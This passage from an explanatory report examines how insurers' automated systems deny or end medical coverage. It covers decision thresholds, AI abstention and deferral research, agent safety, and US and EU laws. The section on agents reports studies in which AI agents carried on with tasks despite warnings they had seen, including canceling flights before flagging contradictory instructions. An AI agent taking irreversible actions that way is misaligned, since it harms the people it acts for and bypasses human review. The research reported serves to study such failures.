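where A and B are the later benefits of preserving and developing, and E means the expected value. The first term is what someone can expect by learning the facts and then choosing. The second is what they can expect by choosing on today's averages. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on disliking risk.

For a nursing-facility patient, ending coverage corresponds to developing the land. Suppose p is 20%, H is $20,000, and her stay would otherwise last 20 days. Without a review, the insurer should still end coverage after three days, because ending it would cause an expected $4,000 of harm, while paying for the other 17 days would waste an expected $6,800. A review that establishes whether she needs the care avoids both losses, so the information is worth $4,000. Waiting three days for it costs an expected $1,200.

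The OECD notes that this argument requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If a patient's file sits unread for 57 days of a 60-day review, continuing coverage protects her but produces no information during those days.

### When the harm grows, p is unknown or care hasn't started

The example used the same H for a three-day review and a 60-day one. That suits a nursing facility, where much of the danger may come from the move home itself, but other harms grow with the wait. Someone who loses a disability benefit worth $50 a day might suffer $100 of lasting harm in three days, but $12,000 in 60 days because she is evicted. The threshold falls from 60% to 20% as the wait grows, so she needs her benefit continued more when the review is slow. A faster review is still better, because it reduces the loss from either mistake.

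An insurer needs to know p, the share of its denials that are wrong, only when the threshold lies within p's plausible range. For refused nursing-facility admissions, p could be anywhere from 17% to 99%, or as low as about 8% if half the reversals only reflected missing paperwork. Even 8% is above the three-day threshold. If the range were similar for patients already in a facility, an insurer could justify continuing their coverage for three days without knowing p. The thresholds for 14 and 60 days fall within the range, so the insurer would need to have someone check a random sample of its denials before it could justify coverage for that long.

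The same comparison applies to a first request, since going without care can hurt someone whether or not an insurer approved it last month, but C differs. Nursing care is provided a day at a time, so an insurer could pay for three days during a review and stop if the refusal was right. An operation can't be stopped this way. If the insurer pays for a $50,000 operation before the appeal ends, the reviewer has nothing left to decide, and C is $50,000 however quickly reviewers work. With H at $20,000, the threshold is 71%. Patients waiting for such an operation need a quick decision much more than they need provisional approval.

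### Objections to continuing by default

The first objection to continuing coverage during an appeal is the cost, which members and taxpayers eventually pay. Medicare Advantage patients filed 625,608 appeals against the end of post-acute care in 17 months, and reviewers upheld the decision to end care in 51% of them. Paying an extra $1,500 in each upheld case would have cost about $340 million a year, or roughly $10 for each of the 35 million members. The true figure might be lower, because home care costs less and coverage often lasts until the first decision anyway, or higher if more people appealed. Ten dollars a year seems a small price for this protection, though $340 million could also pay for a lot of other people's care.

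More people would probably appeal, including some who knew they had recovered. Suppose insurers send 100 notices, 20 of them wrongly. If 30 patients appeal and 15 are right, p, the share of appeals that are right, is 50%. If all 100 appeal to get the free days, p falls to 20%. Continuing to pay during the review is then still better if the review takes three days, but not if it takes 14. The extra appeals would also lengthen the wait. This objection is serious for disability benefits, where judges upheld 80% of cutoffs after people had received payments for two years or more. A three-day review gives people much less reason to appeal just for the money.

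Unneeded treatment can also harm the patient. A longer stay in a nursing facility may expose her to infection, and C should include that harm. Counting it as $100 a day raises the three-day threshold only from 7% to 8%, and a patient whose coverage continues can still choose to go home. For a toxic drug or major surgery, the harm could be large enough to reverse the result.

It is hard to put a dollar value on health. The dissenting judge in *American Hospital Supply* complained that Posner never gave numbers for his own formula, and doubted that anyone could. But a decision-maker can calculate how large H would have to be to justify continuing coverage, without choosing a value for H. With a three-day review and p at 49%, continuing is better if a wrongful cutoff causes, on average, more than about $1,560 of irreparable harm. With p at 13%, the threshold is about $10,000. People who disagree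 about the dollar value of losing the ability to walk may still agree that it exceeds $1,560. An insurer that stops coverage anyway is also putting a dollar value on health, without stating it.

It may seem unfair to keep paying for someone who has recovered while another person has never received care. This objection can change the answer if the program has a fixed number of places. Suppose the three days of care would otherwise go to someone on a waiting list who would suffer the same $20,000 harm without them. C is then $21,500 and the threshold is about 52%, so continuing is better only when the denial is more likely wrong than right. Medicare Advantage plans have no such list for post-acute care, and stopping one patient's coverage doesn't automatically start another's. For these plans, the unfairness is a better reason to review first requests quickly than to end other people's care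 sooner.

### What changes when software decides

Software can repeat one mistake across many cases, which can also lengthen the wait for a correction. Suppose a new program ends coverage for 1,000 people, and each decision has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 100 people lose coverage wrongly, and an office that decides 50 appeals a day can reach them all in two days. If instead there is a 10% chance that the whole rule is wrong, usually nobody is harmed, but when people are, all 1,000 need a reversal and the last of them waits 20 days. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but the average harm is greater in the second if the harm to each person grows with the wait.

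Correlated errors are also easier to detect early. Before the cutoffs take effect, reviewers could spend a day checking a random 50 of the 1,000 cases. If the rule is wrong, nearly all 50 will be wrong. Continuing everyone's coverage for that day, at $500 each, would waste an expected $450,000, while stopping it immediately would cause an expected $2 million of harm if H is $20,000. A day's delay is worth more for a new program than for an ordinary set of human decisions, because reviewers can learn so much about the rest from the first few cases.

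The comparison also depends on an accurate p, and software can give a misleading one. If a program reports 95% confidence that a denial is correct, p appears to be 5%, which is below the 7% threshold. If such denials are right only 85% of the time, p is 15% and coverage should continue. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) describes a model that identified when patients moved from one line of treatment to the next. It rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 in 96% of cases. After clinicians had checked the 28% of patients with the lowest confidence ratings, the model was fully right about 77.7% of the rest, compared with 70.1% when they had checked patients at random. Clinicians using the ratings still had to check 62% of patients to bring the remaining error down to 5%.

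A model's confidence may be least reliable for unusual patients. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave the same confidence scores to textbook cases as to cases outside the conditions in which the models had been validated. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which letting a model abstain hurt patients with under-represented conditions, even though its confidence looked accurate on average.

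Even when a program gives an accurate probability, the next step in the process can discard it. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, call this "hardening". In their invented example, an emergency patient with chest pain has a 52% chance of acid reflux and a 30% chance of one of three dangerous conditions. If the model passes on only the label "reflux", the patient's risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days appears to be 0.1%. Weighting the risk under each possible diagnosis by that diagnosis's probability gives 5.6%. An insurer could make the same mistake by recording a patient who has an 80% chance of having recovered only as "recovered", even though p is 20%, nearly three times the threshold for a three-day review.

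Calibrated probabilities may not describe the individual patient. Humpherys and Jones point out that a model that gives every patient the population average is perfectly calibrated but can't identify who is at risk. They argue that coverage decisions should depend on the patient's own risk and on a threshold justified by the consequences of acting and not acting.

### Models that abstain or hand over a case

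Machine-learning researchers have long studied systems that can decline to answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing the loss from an error against the loss from declining to decide. If a mistake costs $20,000 and a human check costs $300, a system should hand over any case it has more than a 1.5% chance of getting wrong, assuming the person is always right. In selective prediction, researchers measure how many errors a model makes as it answers a larger share of cases. In learning to defer, the system uses a rule to choose which cases go to a person.

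Large language models often fail to abstain when they should. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, removed the correct answer from multiple-choice medical questions and added the option "I abstain", which the models rarely chose. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, found that an explicit option to abstain made models more cautious, while larger models and more elaborate prompts helped little. A program that can only approve or deny therefore lacks one of the few features known to help.

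A system that declines to decide can ask for a missing record or pass the case to a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models diagnose, ask for more information, or defer in 50 synthetic medical cases, each at four levels of evidence. At least two of the models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. One model asked for more information in half the cases where it already had all the evidence. Another chose to diagnose 92% of the time once it had three-quarters of the evidence. The choice of model could therefore determine whether a patient with an incomplete file got a request for records or an immediate decision. The answers to the first model's requests didn't reliably make its diagnoses more accurate.

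Handing a case to a person also takes time, which much of the research ignores. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most work on deferral considers one model and one human and learns the rule from past data. The method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) accounts for a queue by handing over a case when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of adding the case to the queue. If a wrong answer costs $20,000 and the model is 95% accurate on a case, the expected cost is $1,000. The case goes to a person on a quiet day, when adding it to the queue costs $300, but the model's answer stands when the queue is so long that adding it costs $2,000.

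When the queue is full, the system in the study has to accept the model's answer. This makes sense for answering questions, but it could be dangerous for benefits, because an insurer's denial could take effect just because reviewers are busy. Saketos and colleagues also apply the same penalty for waiting to every case, although a patient who keeps her therapy during the review can wait much more safely than one who has gone home without it. If coverage continued whenever the queue was full, overload would cost the insurer money without adding to the patient's danger.

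As a useful precaution, the method assumes the model's accuracy is low until people have checked enough cases. Only these checks show whether the model was right, so a system that relied on the model too early might stop collecting the evidence that would reveal the mistake. An insurer that learns about errors only from appeals has the same problem with denials that nobody challenges.

*DoC* (2026) treats timing as part of the decision. Its model follows a conversation between a patient and a clinician, and at each point either waits or commits to a diagnosis. The paper assesses whether the model's predictions are timely and stable as well as accurate. But it measures delay within a conversation, where waiting for another answer usually does little harm. A model for benefits decisions would need to account for what the patient loses with each day of delay and whether she keeps her care in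 the meantime.

### Agents and irreversible actions

An agent is software that takes actions, such as changing a record or sending a notice, as well as giving answers. Some researchers try to make agents more careful with actions they can't undo. Earlier work trained systems to avoid states from which they couldn't reliably return, and *POLAR* (2026) rates how reversible each proposed action is on a graded scale.

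Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that can't be undone. Unfamiliar actions go into the most serious class, and the software asks a person before taking any action in the three most serious classes. They tested the method on records of 2,158 past agent runs. It would have stopped to ask before all 29 harmful actions they could identify in attacks on the agents, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked only nine more times than the simpler rule. However, all 11 additional catches depended on treating web visits as possible leaks, and no one used the system during the test.

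Waghmare and Sufi's definition of a fully reversible action is useful for benefit cutoffs. The system must have saved the earlier state and have the authority to restore it, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. An insurer can restore a patient's coverage in its database within seconds, but if she has already left the facility, that doesn't give her back her place or the therapy she missed. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that an action can hurt people before anyone compensates them. Their classes can include a time limit for undoing an action, but their tests don't compare that limit with how long a human review takes.

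Agents often act when they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair were identical except for one change that made it wrong to proceed with one of them. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and held back on 59.1% of those they shouldn't have. They were no more likely to hold back when an action would change something than when they only had to report information. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

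In the study, more capable models weren't reliably more restrained. Newer Claude and Gemini models showed more restraint than earlier ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but showed less. In 74% of the failures where the warning appeared only during the task, the agent had seen the warning and carried on. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and some may do better, but an agency can't assume that its software will pause just because the case file contains a reason to.

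*Revisable by Design* (2026) proves, within a formal model of agents, that a better underlying model can't make actions already taken easier to undo. Only changing the tools or the order of work can do that, for example by leaving irreversible steps until later. In a coverage system, the program could collect records, estimate recovery and draft a notice first, and stop payment only after a reviewer had decided. If the estimate was wrong, the insurer would pay for some extra days of care, and the patient would still be in the facility when someone found the mistake.

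## Rules and system designs that limit automated denials

Most lawmakers who have tried to control automated denials let software approve care but require a clinician to decide any denial. Software can then speed up approvals, which make up most decisions, without refusing anyone care.

A rule helps a patient who has just lost her care if it shortens the wait for a correction or keeps the care going in the meantime. A rule that requires a clinician to make the decision may do neither.

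### Medicare's rule on algorithms

CMS's current rule for Medicare Advantage plans took effect in January 2024. The agency's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) explains that a plan may use an algorithm to help make coverage decisions, but must base each decision on the patient's own history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another professional with expertise in the relevant field must review any denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it.

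The guidance also covers the practice at issue in the nH Predict lawsuits. A plan can use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but "that prediction alone" can't justify ending post-acute care. The plan can end care only if the patient no longer qualifies on the day it ends, and it must reassess her before sending the notice. If her doctor orders a nursing facility and she meets Medicare's criteria for one, the plan can't redirect her to a cheaper setting.

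Frances Walter's insurer stopped paying on almost exactly the predicted day, which this guidance forbids if the prediction was the only reason. But a medical director had cited the estimate in her case, so the requirement for a physician would not have prevented the denial. A hurried reassessment that agrees with the forecast may also be enough to satisfy the rule against relying on the prediction "alone." Ziegler notes that Senate investigators complained that CMS hadn't explained clearly enough how plans should separate predictions from decisions about post-acute care. CMS proposed a further safeguard for automated systems in November 2024 but left it out of the final rule the following April, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

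CMS can enforce the 2024 rule with warnings, corrective plans, fines, and bans on marketing or enrolling new members. That year, it planned to audit insurers covering about 88% of Medicare Advantage members, with physicians rereading a selection of denied requests. An audit may improve an insurer's later decisions, but it comes too late for most of the patients whose files the auditors read. The inspector general later examined nursing-facility admissions that plans refused in June 2024, when the rule had been in force for five months. Plans still reversed nearly every refusal that patients appealed. The rule did not change the appeal deadlines.

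### State laws

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent professional may make those decisions, after considering the patient's history and the recommendation of the patient's doctor. AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) lets the state regulator fine a health plan for each failure but sets no amount. A denial letter to a doctor must give the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible, so the doctor could get a simple mistake corrected the same day.

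An older provision in the same section of California law gives more protection to patients already in a facility. When an insurer reviews ongoing care, that care can't stop until the treating doctor knows of the decision and has agreed to a care plan that suits the patient's needs. The doctor can therefore delay an unsafe discharge, but once the doctor agrees to a plan, care can stop even if the patient is still appealing.

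Four states passed laws in 2025. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) does not mention software, but it requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical denial individually and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Earlier versions had targeted AI, according to the American Medical Association's *State legislative update*. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* explains that Arizona also dropped a requirement that the director physically sign a denial of prior authorization, though the insurer must keep a record of who was responsible.

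The Texas Legislature banned insurers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". The law's definition of such a system covers any algorithm that suggests or recommends a decision, so Cigna couldn't avoid the law by arguing that PxDx isn't AI. But an earlier draft, Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, also barred software from suggesting or assisting with a denial. Because legislators removed those words, an insurer could argue that a program may still recommend a denial as long as a physician makes it. A patient's lawyer could reply that a physician who follows the program's recommendation has let it make part of the decision.

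Maryland's law has a similar gap. It bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care, yet the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) requires insurers to report every quarter whether they used software in making their denials. The two provisions are consistent only if software can contribute to a denial without making it, in which case the ban mainly determines who makes the final decision.

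Nebraska's law does more about timing than the other laws. Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial and treats a request as approved if the insurer misses its deadline. In 2028, the deadline for urgent requests drops from 72 hours to 48. If a hospital asks in time for a longer stay and the insurer doesn't answer before the approved days run out, the insurer must keep paying until it answers. A doctor who disagrees with a medical denial can ask to discuss it with the reviewer within three business days, and in an urgent case the insurer must say within one more business day whether it has changed its decision. A wrong denial in an urgent case could therefore be reversed within four business days without a formal appeal.

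Insurers can get around some of these rules. The Nebraska deadline starts only once they have "all necessary information", so they can postpone it by asking for another record. An insurer that is running out of time can also avoid automatic approval by quickly issuing a denial. The state bars insurers from rewarding reviewers based on how many denials they issue, but a target for length of stay, like naviHealth's, would probably still be legal.

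At least ten more laws followed in 2026. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) adds one in Indiana and a second Maryland law, which lets the insurance commissioner investigate a significant rise in denials. Minnesota now requires a state-licensed physician to issue every denial, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *Key MMA Priorities Signed into Law by Gov. Walz*. The Illinois and Indiana laws concern "downcoding", in which an insurer pays a claim at a lower rate, so they affect bills more than access to care.

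Several of these laws require disclosure. Washington insurers must report the percentage of their denials made with AI's help and give patients the credentials of the clinician who oversaw a denial, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Iowa lets software do the first review of a request but requires a qualified person to make any denial. Georgia's rule is similar but doesn't explicitly require telling patients about the software.

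| Law | Does it shorten the wait? | Does it keep care going meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule | No | No |
| California SB 1120 | No new deadline | Yes, under the older provision, until the treating doctor agrees to a care plan |
| Arizona HB 2175 | No | No |
| Maryland HB 820 | No | No |
| Nebraska LB 77 | Yes, if the insurer misses a deadline or changes its mind after a discussion | Only in hospital, when the insurer is late |
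| Texas SB 815 | No | No |
| Utah SB 319 | Limits the time for first decisions | Sets minimum approval periods for chronic and long-term care |
| Washington SB 5395 | Sets timelines for first decisions | No |

### The reach of state law and the federal challenge

State laws on coverage decisions generally don't apply to plans that employers fund themselves, or to Medicare Advantage, where federal standards preempt them. The federal claims rule requires an employer plan to consult a health professional when it decides an appeal on medical grounds, but not when it first denies a claim. So for most workers with employer insurance, no federal or state rule clearly stops a computer program from issuing the first denial.

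In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, complaining that "excessive State regulation thwarts" American companies. KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* describes resistance from states of both parties. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal them. Congress could override them, but in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill, and Congress hasn't passed a general override since.

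Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally doesn't displace state insurance regulation unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. A broad federal AI law that didn't mention insurers might therefore leave Nebraska's deadlines in place. Arizona's law would also be difficult to displace, because it doesn't regulate AI by name.

### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions cover consent, contracts and decisions that national law authorizes, and they are narrower for health data. When an organization relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand human involvement and contest the result.

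The EU's Court of Justice extended this right in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a predicted discharge date could count as an automated decision even if a doctor made the final denial. This reasoning fits the dispute over nH Predict better than American rules about a "sole basis" do, although a patient would still have to prove how heavily the doctor relied on the forecast.

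The GDPR gives an organization a month to respond to a request for human review of an automated decision, and two more months if the request is complex. The request doesn't suspend the decision, so a patient in a nursing facility would meanwhile depend on whatever protection her country's benefits law gives her.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems. These include programs that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits and health services, and programs that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A private insurer's tool for refusing treatment isn't clearly on the list. Organizations that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them, notify the people affected, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. None of these duties sets a deadline for restoring a benefit. They were due to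 start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU negotiators later agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027.

### How carefully people check recommendations

Many insurers say that clinicians already make their denials. A representative of Minnesota's nonprofit insurers told legislators that state law required this before the 2026 bill, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives (2026). In the insurance commissioners' survey, 12% of companies selling individual health insurance said they were using or exploring AI to deny prior authorizations, compared with 68% for approving them. If those answers are accurate, a ban on denials by software alone changes little for most insurers.

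The benefit of a human decision depends on how often the person notices that the software is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers planted the errors, and classifying a scan differs from deciding coverage, but these radiologists were specialists who could see the whole image.

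Evidence from Michigan's unemployment system supports the same conclusion. Fraud findings with some staff involvement were wrong about half as often as those the system made alone. Human involvement seems to have helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and nearly half of the findings involving staff were still wrong.

Human reviewers can catch some of a program's errors under the right conditions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child-welfare workers after a technical fault had caused their software to miscalculate some risk scores. The workers, who had other information about each family and could overrule the program, were less likely to follow the mistaken scores than the correct ones. Insurers' reviewers may be less independent. Stanford Health Policy reports concerns that they lack the time, expertise and incentive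 to question a recommendation.

If Cigna's doctors had spent ten minutes on each of the 300,000 claims they denied in two months, instead of about a second, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, which is roughly 145 doctors working full time for those two months. None of the laws described here sets a minimum reading time or requires an insurer to measure how often its reviewers disagree with the software. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons among the real scans. Insurers could similarly insert claims from invented patients, with bad recommendations attached, and count how many their reviewers caught.

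Better checking would prevent some harm. If it cut wrong denials from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100, 10 patients would keep their care, but the other 10 would wait as long as before for their appeals, with no more protection in the meantime.

The effect of a clinician's review also depends on whether the patient's coverage continues until the decision. If it does, the insurer pays for the time a careful review takes, and the patient loses nothing. But if a patient is waiting in hospital for a first approval, a careful review keeps her there longer and delays any appeal.

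### A hold when the review would come too late

A coverage system could also automatically keep paying for care until the review is decided if the review is likely to finish after the patient could suffer lasting harm. The treating clinician would enter the earliest date on which losing the care might cause permanent damage, and the system would use recent cases to estimate when the review will finish.

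In the invented case of the stroke patient, the son asked for a second review on Friday 13 March, and the reviewers had up to 14 days. If they usually took the full 14 days, any harm date before 27 March would have triggered a hold. The insurer would have paid for seven more days, or $3,150, and she wouldn't have been at home on the Monday when she fell.

Medicare's hospital-discharge rule and Medicaid's continuation rule protect everyone in a category who appeals in time. This is simpler than forecasting who will be harmed, and no law described here relies on such a forecast. A forecast becomes useful when legislators aren't willing to pay for a hold in every case.

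The weak point is the harm date, since nobody can predict the day of a fall. When a clinician can't give a date, the system should probably keep the benefit in place if the review will be short. For a long review, it also has to weigh the cost of the extra care, as in the threshold formula. Facilities earn money from extra days, so they might enter tomorrow's date for every patient. An insurer might promise a quick review to avoid continuing the benefit, then overrun. A regulator could compare the dates that facilities enter and make the insurer pay for every day beyond its estimate.

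### An urgency flag that only goes up

Software could also look for signs that an ordinary request is urgent, such as an open wound, a chemotherapy order or a patient who lives alone. It could move such a request to the 72-hour timetable, but only a clinician could take a request off that timetable, and the clinician would have to record a reason.

Radiology departments use software in a similar way. Under the US rule, programs that alert doctors to time-sensitive scans don't remove cases from the reading queue. In Medicare Advantage, a doctor's statement already works as a one-way flag, because the plan has to accept it. Software would extend this to patients whose doctors didn't know to make the statement or forgot to.

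Moving one request up the queue pushes others back, so the flag helps only while it is fairly rare. If the program flagged 90% of requests as urgent, reviewers would learn almost nothing from it, and a patient whose danger the software missed would wait behind nearly everyone. Doctors would also learn which words trigger the flag and might use them for requests that aren't urgent. An insurer has the opposite temptation and could set the program to flag so few requests that it made no difference. Checking a sample of unflagged requests every month would show whether the program was missing urgent cases. Detecting overuse by doctors would require comparing flagged requests with the patients' records.

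### No new denial without new facts

One possible rule would let a patient who has won an appeal keep her benefit until the insurer shows that something has changed. CMS already requires Medicare Advantage plans to describe the change, but only after the patient appeals again. It hasn't adopted the proposed 14-day bar on new notices.

Social Security has had a stronger rule for disability benefits since 1984. The agency generally can't end them unless the evidence shows that the person's condition has improved since the last decision in their favor. It must find this improvement before it stops payments, whether or not the person appeals. There are exceptions, including for fraud and some earlier mistakes.

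A coverage system could apply the same principle by blocking a termination notice unless the file contained a later assessment showing a relevant change. If the reviewer had extended a stay because the patient couldn't climb the stairs at home, the insurer would need evidence that she now could, and an unrelated improvement, such as a better appetite, would not be enough.

This rule would also protect some mistaken approvals, so insurers would need a way to reopen clear mistakes. Insurers could get around the rule by testing often. If one test in ten showed improvement by chance alone, an insurer that tested a patient every day for ten days would have a 65% chance of getting at least one such result. Requiring two assessments in a row to show improvement, with the facility rather than the insurer doing them, would make this harder. The rule would also have to cover short approvals that simply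 expire.

### A limit on the overturn rate

A regulator could suspend denials that rely on a particular program once reviewers overturned too many of them. The insurer would then have to continue ongoing care, or have a clinician decide each case without seeing the program's output, until someone found out what was wrong.

In 2023, CMS did something close to this when it made states stop ending Medicaid coverage by household until they fixed their systems. The second Maryland law gives the insurance commissioner a reason to investigate but no automatic power to suspend. Under the AI Act, an organization must stop using a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, but the organization makes that judgment itself. Texas has an automatic limit based on approvals. Insurers there must exempt a doctor from prior authorization for a service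 if they approved at least 90% of the doctor's recent requests for it.

A program with few appeals is more likely to reach the limit by chance. Suppose the limit is 50% and reviewers would normally overturn 30% of a program's appealed denials. The chance of reaching the limit by luck would be about 5% after 20 appeals and negligible after 100. UnitedHealth received about 1,000 appeals over nursing-facility admissions in June 2024, so a program of that size would reach 100 appeals within days, while a small insurer's might take a year.

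Insurers could also easily manipulate an overturn rate, sometimes in ways that would hurt patients. An insurer could lower its rate by fighting appeals it now concedes, settling disputes by telephone before they counted as appeals, or renaming the program after every update to restart the count. The rate also leaves out people who never appeal. A limit based on a random sample of all denials would be harder to manipulate and would include errors that nobody had challenged, but the regulator would have to pay clinicians to read the files.

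### Logs of the time until care resumes

All of these designs need a record of how long people go without a benefit, which insurers don't now have to publish. Maryland comes closest to requiring one, because its insurers must report how long they took to decide emergency and non-emergency complaints. But those figures leave out the time a patient went without care before she complained, and any time between the decision and when her care resumed.

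A better log would record when the insurer decided, when payment stopped, when the patient appealed, when she won, and when her care resumed. It would also record which version of the program the insurer used, what it recommended, and which documents the clinician opened. Those last entries would have resolved much of the three-year dispute in the Lokken case. Insurers would have to keep them longer than the six months specified in the AI Act, since Gene Lokken's family sued 16 months after his coverage ended.

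Insurers could make their restoration times look shorter by recording the day they changed their database instead of the day the patient's care resumed. Averages can mislead even when every entry is accurate. Suppose 100 people win their appeals and 60 resume care after two days, but the other 40 never do because they have died, moved away or given up. The average time for completed restorations would be two days, which leaves out those 40 people. An insurer could instead report how many of all the people it cut off were receiving care again after three, seven, 14 and 30 days, and how many never were.
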